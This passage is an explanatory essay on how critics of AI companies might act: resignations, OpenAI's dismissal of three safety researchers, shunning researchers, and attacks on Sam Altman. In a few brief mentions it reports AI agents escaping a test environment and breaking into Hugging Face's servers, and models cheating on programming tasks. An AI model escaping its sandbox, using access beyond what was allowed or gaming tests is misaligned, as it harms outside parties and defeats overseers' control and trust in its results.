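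This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Fortune (2026) notes that more senior people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023, and suggests the public was readier to listen this time. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The *Wall Street Journal* also published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, which must have helped.

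The political effect is less clear. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But Sanders's office had announced his bill to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". METR later found that Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The resignation informed many people and may have made a law more likely, but it did not noticeably slow the company.

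### What if they had left earlier or never joined?

Even if Coxon was one of 300 critical researchers who together account for half of all progress, his departure would add only about five hours to an eight-month halving time. His warning was surely more useful to people who want to slow AI. He could give it only because he had worked at both companies, and it carried more weight because Hubinger and Marks were still there to support it. If none of the three had taken these jobs, Coxon could only have guessed at what the staff believed, like other outside critics.

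The effect is larger when many people leave together. Suppose the petition's 1,300 signatories were all among the 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues counted at the top companies, and all of them resigned. With p = 0.5, progress would slow by 14 percent, and the halving time would rise from eight months to 9.3. If the companies then doubled their staff each year, as they recently have, they would return to their old size in about five months. They would also have lost more than a thousand people who wanted to be able to slow down. The signatories probably include people in other jobs, and the companies have grown since that count, so the true slowdown could well be smaller.

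A credible threat to resign could achieve more than resigning, because a company might make concessions to keep its staff. Only current employees whom the company wants to keep can make such a threat.

But people worried about AI who join AI companies also help build the technology. They helped found several frontier companies and developed some of the methods that made chatbots popular. If they had all refused at the beginning, when few others could have done the work, they might have delayed AI much more than a mass resignation would now. Nobody can say how much more, or whether less cautious people would have taken their place a few years later.

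Worried people who stay may also become less effective. Hirschman observed that officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's government became predictable, so their colleagues could let them object and then ignore them. Amodei's friendly response to Coxon might be an example, since it is easier to agree with a critic than to do what he asks.

By 2026, public resignations and organised pressure from inside seem more useful than quiet exits, but stigma is likely to produce mostly quiet exits. A student who doesn't apply to Anthropic because her friends would disapprove has no inside knowledge to reveal, and a researcher who leaves to escape embarrassment may not want to draw attention to where he worked. Critics would get more from people like Coxon if they welcomed those who speak out, including those who haven't yet resigned.

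### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employers can exclude people too, and they may exclude the people critics of AI most want to stay. AI safety researchers are at risk of this if their managers come to see them as disloyal. Similarly, participants in some public-goods games fined players who had contributed generously.

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 9 October 2026) covers a letter in which they gave their own version to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

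OpenAI said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't describe what the researchers had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni worked with other companies on a commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

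Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. Safety researchers are also especially exposed to confidentiality rules, because someone who helps an independent investigator must constantly decide what to reveal, while an engineer who makes training more efficient rarely needs to talk to anyone outside the company.

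The three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The dismissals also show the limits of researchers' influence. The day after the news broke, Curi described them as a signal of how much dissent OpenAI would tolerate.

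Someone in this position needs another job, preferably in safety research. If critics had persuaded universities and nonprofits to shun anyone who had worked at OpenAI, all three would have been excluded first by the company and then by people who share their concerns. Employees deciding whether to speak to an evaluator would notice that too.

### Whom would critics shun?

Critics could try to avoid harming safety work by shunning only capabilities researchers, but the same work often advances both safety and capabilities. In training on human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This can make the first model less likely to give harmful answers, and it also makes the model better at following instructions,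 which is what customers pay for.

Other safety work has similar side effects. A researcher who finds out why a model cheats on programming tasks makes it safer, but also shows the company how to get better programs from it. Developers can use even a test for dangerous abilities to learn which of their changes made a model more capable. Safety work may also lead customers and regulators to trust a product that the company would otherwise have had to delay.

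Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic go further and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. Nolan reports them saying that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, although the consequences can be more severe when one goes wrong. If they were entirely right, capabilities research would be a form of safety research, and there would be little reason to sanction it. Marks, however, wrote that developers can "nudge" their models towards better behaviour but can't yet align them reliably. The recent break-ins support his view, since they involved some of the most capable models.

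The overlap therefore doesn't make the two kinds of work identical. A method whose only effect is to halve the compute needed for training is plainly capabilities research. But critics usually have to guess at the effects of a person's work, and three simple rules show how badly this can turn out:

| Rule | Someone critics would shun | Someone they would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Shun everyone at a frontier company | Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's warning | A researcher making training cheaper at a university |
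| Shun only capabilities researchers | Coxon, until the day he resigned | A safety researcher whose methods also make the product more useful |
| Shun anyone at a frontier company who didn't sign the petition | An employee who thought the petition too weak | Amodei, whose company is still building more powerful models |

A fairer rule would be to judge people by what they do when they have a choice, such as whether they publish a dangerous method or help an outside investigator. Colleagues can often do this, but the general public seldom can. A stigma that depends on broad public backlash, as Miller's does, would probably follow the first rule.

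### Threats and attacks on AI companies

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors accuse him of both acts. He faces federal charges as well as state charges that include two counts of attempted murder, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

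In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner was a founder of Stop AI, a protest group that says it removed him that year. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported that a second attack on Altman's home followed within days of the first. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising by July.

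The first attack has the best evidence of a motive. Authorities say Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" from AI and threatened Altman. It allegedly called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses, according to Local News Matters. If he wrote it, he was at least partly motivated by fear of AI. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and calls the prosecution's account false and oversimplified, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Psychosis and fear of AI could both have played a part, because a psychotic person can act on an idea from public debate. The second attack isn't evidence about the effect of criticism unless its motive turns out to be related.

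Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed the protest groups, thinks critics of AI helped to cause the violence. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. An essay described by The AI Daily Brief asks what moral principle limits people to writing articles about AI if it really threatens everyone's life. Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also called an article about himself "incendiary", but later regretted the word.

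PauseAI, the group whose American branch Elmore runs, denies responsibility. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says the suspect joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. It argues that peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone and nobody would urge restraint. Stop AI's account partly supports this. It says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. But he allegedly carried out the attack months later, so the rule may have kept violent talk off the forum without changing his mind.

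Critics of AI are also not the only people who talk about extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause or regulation. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can itself cause resentment and, at the margins, extremism.

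Neither side can prove its case from one attack. If the document is the attacker's, it is reasonable to think that the idea of extinction influenced him. It doesn't follow that people should stop discussing a danger that many experts take seriously, any more than they should stop discussing climate change. The answer to the essay's question is fairly simple, since a large threat justifies only actions that would reduce it. An attack on one executive wouldn't stop thousands of researchers at several companies, and it would discredit the people trying to stop them lawfully.

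The attack did some of that damage. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and had to answer questions about a man she says had little to do with her group. Some members of Stop AI grew anxious about being linked to him. Frightened companies may also become more secretive and give outsiders less access, which would make independent safety research harder.

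Stigmatizing AI researchers carries a more specific risk than warning about AI in general, because it singles out people to blame. A public list of researchers to shun would help someone looking for a target, and organizers can't control who sees it. This risk remains even though most participants will do nothing worse than refuse an invitation, and Miller wants the pressure to stop well short of violence. Critics who boycott a company or press its investors can avoid publishing such a list.
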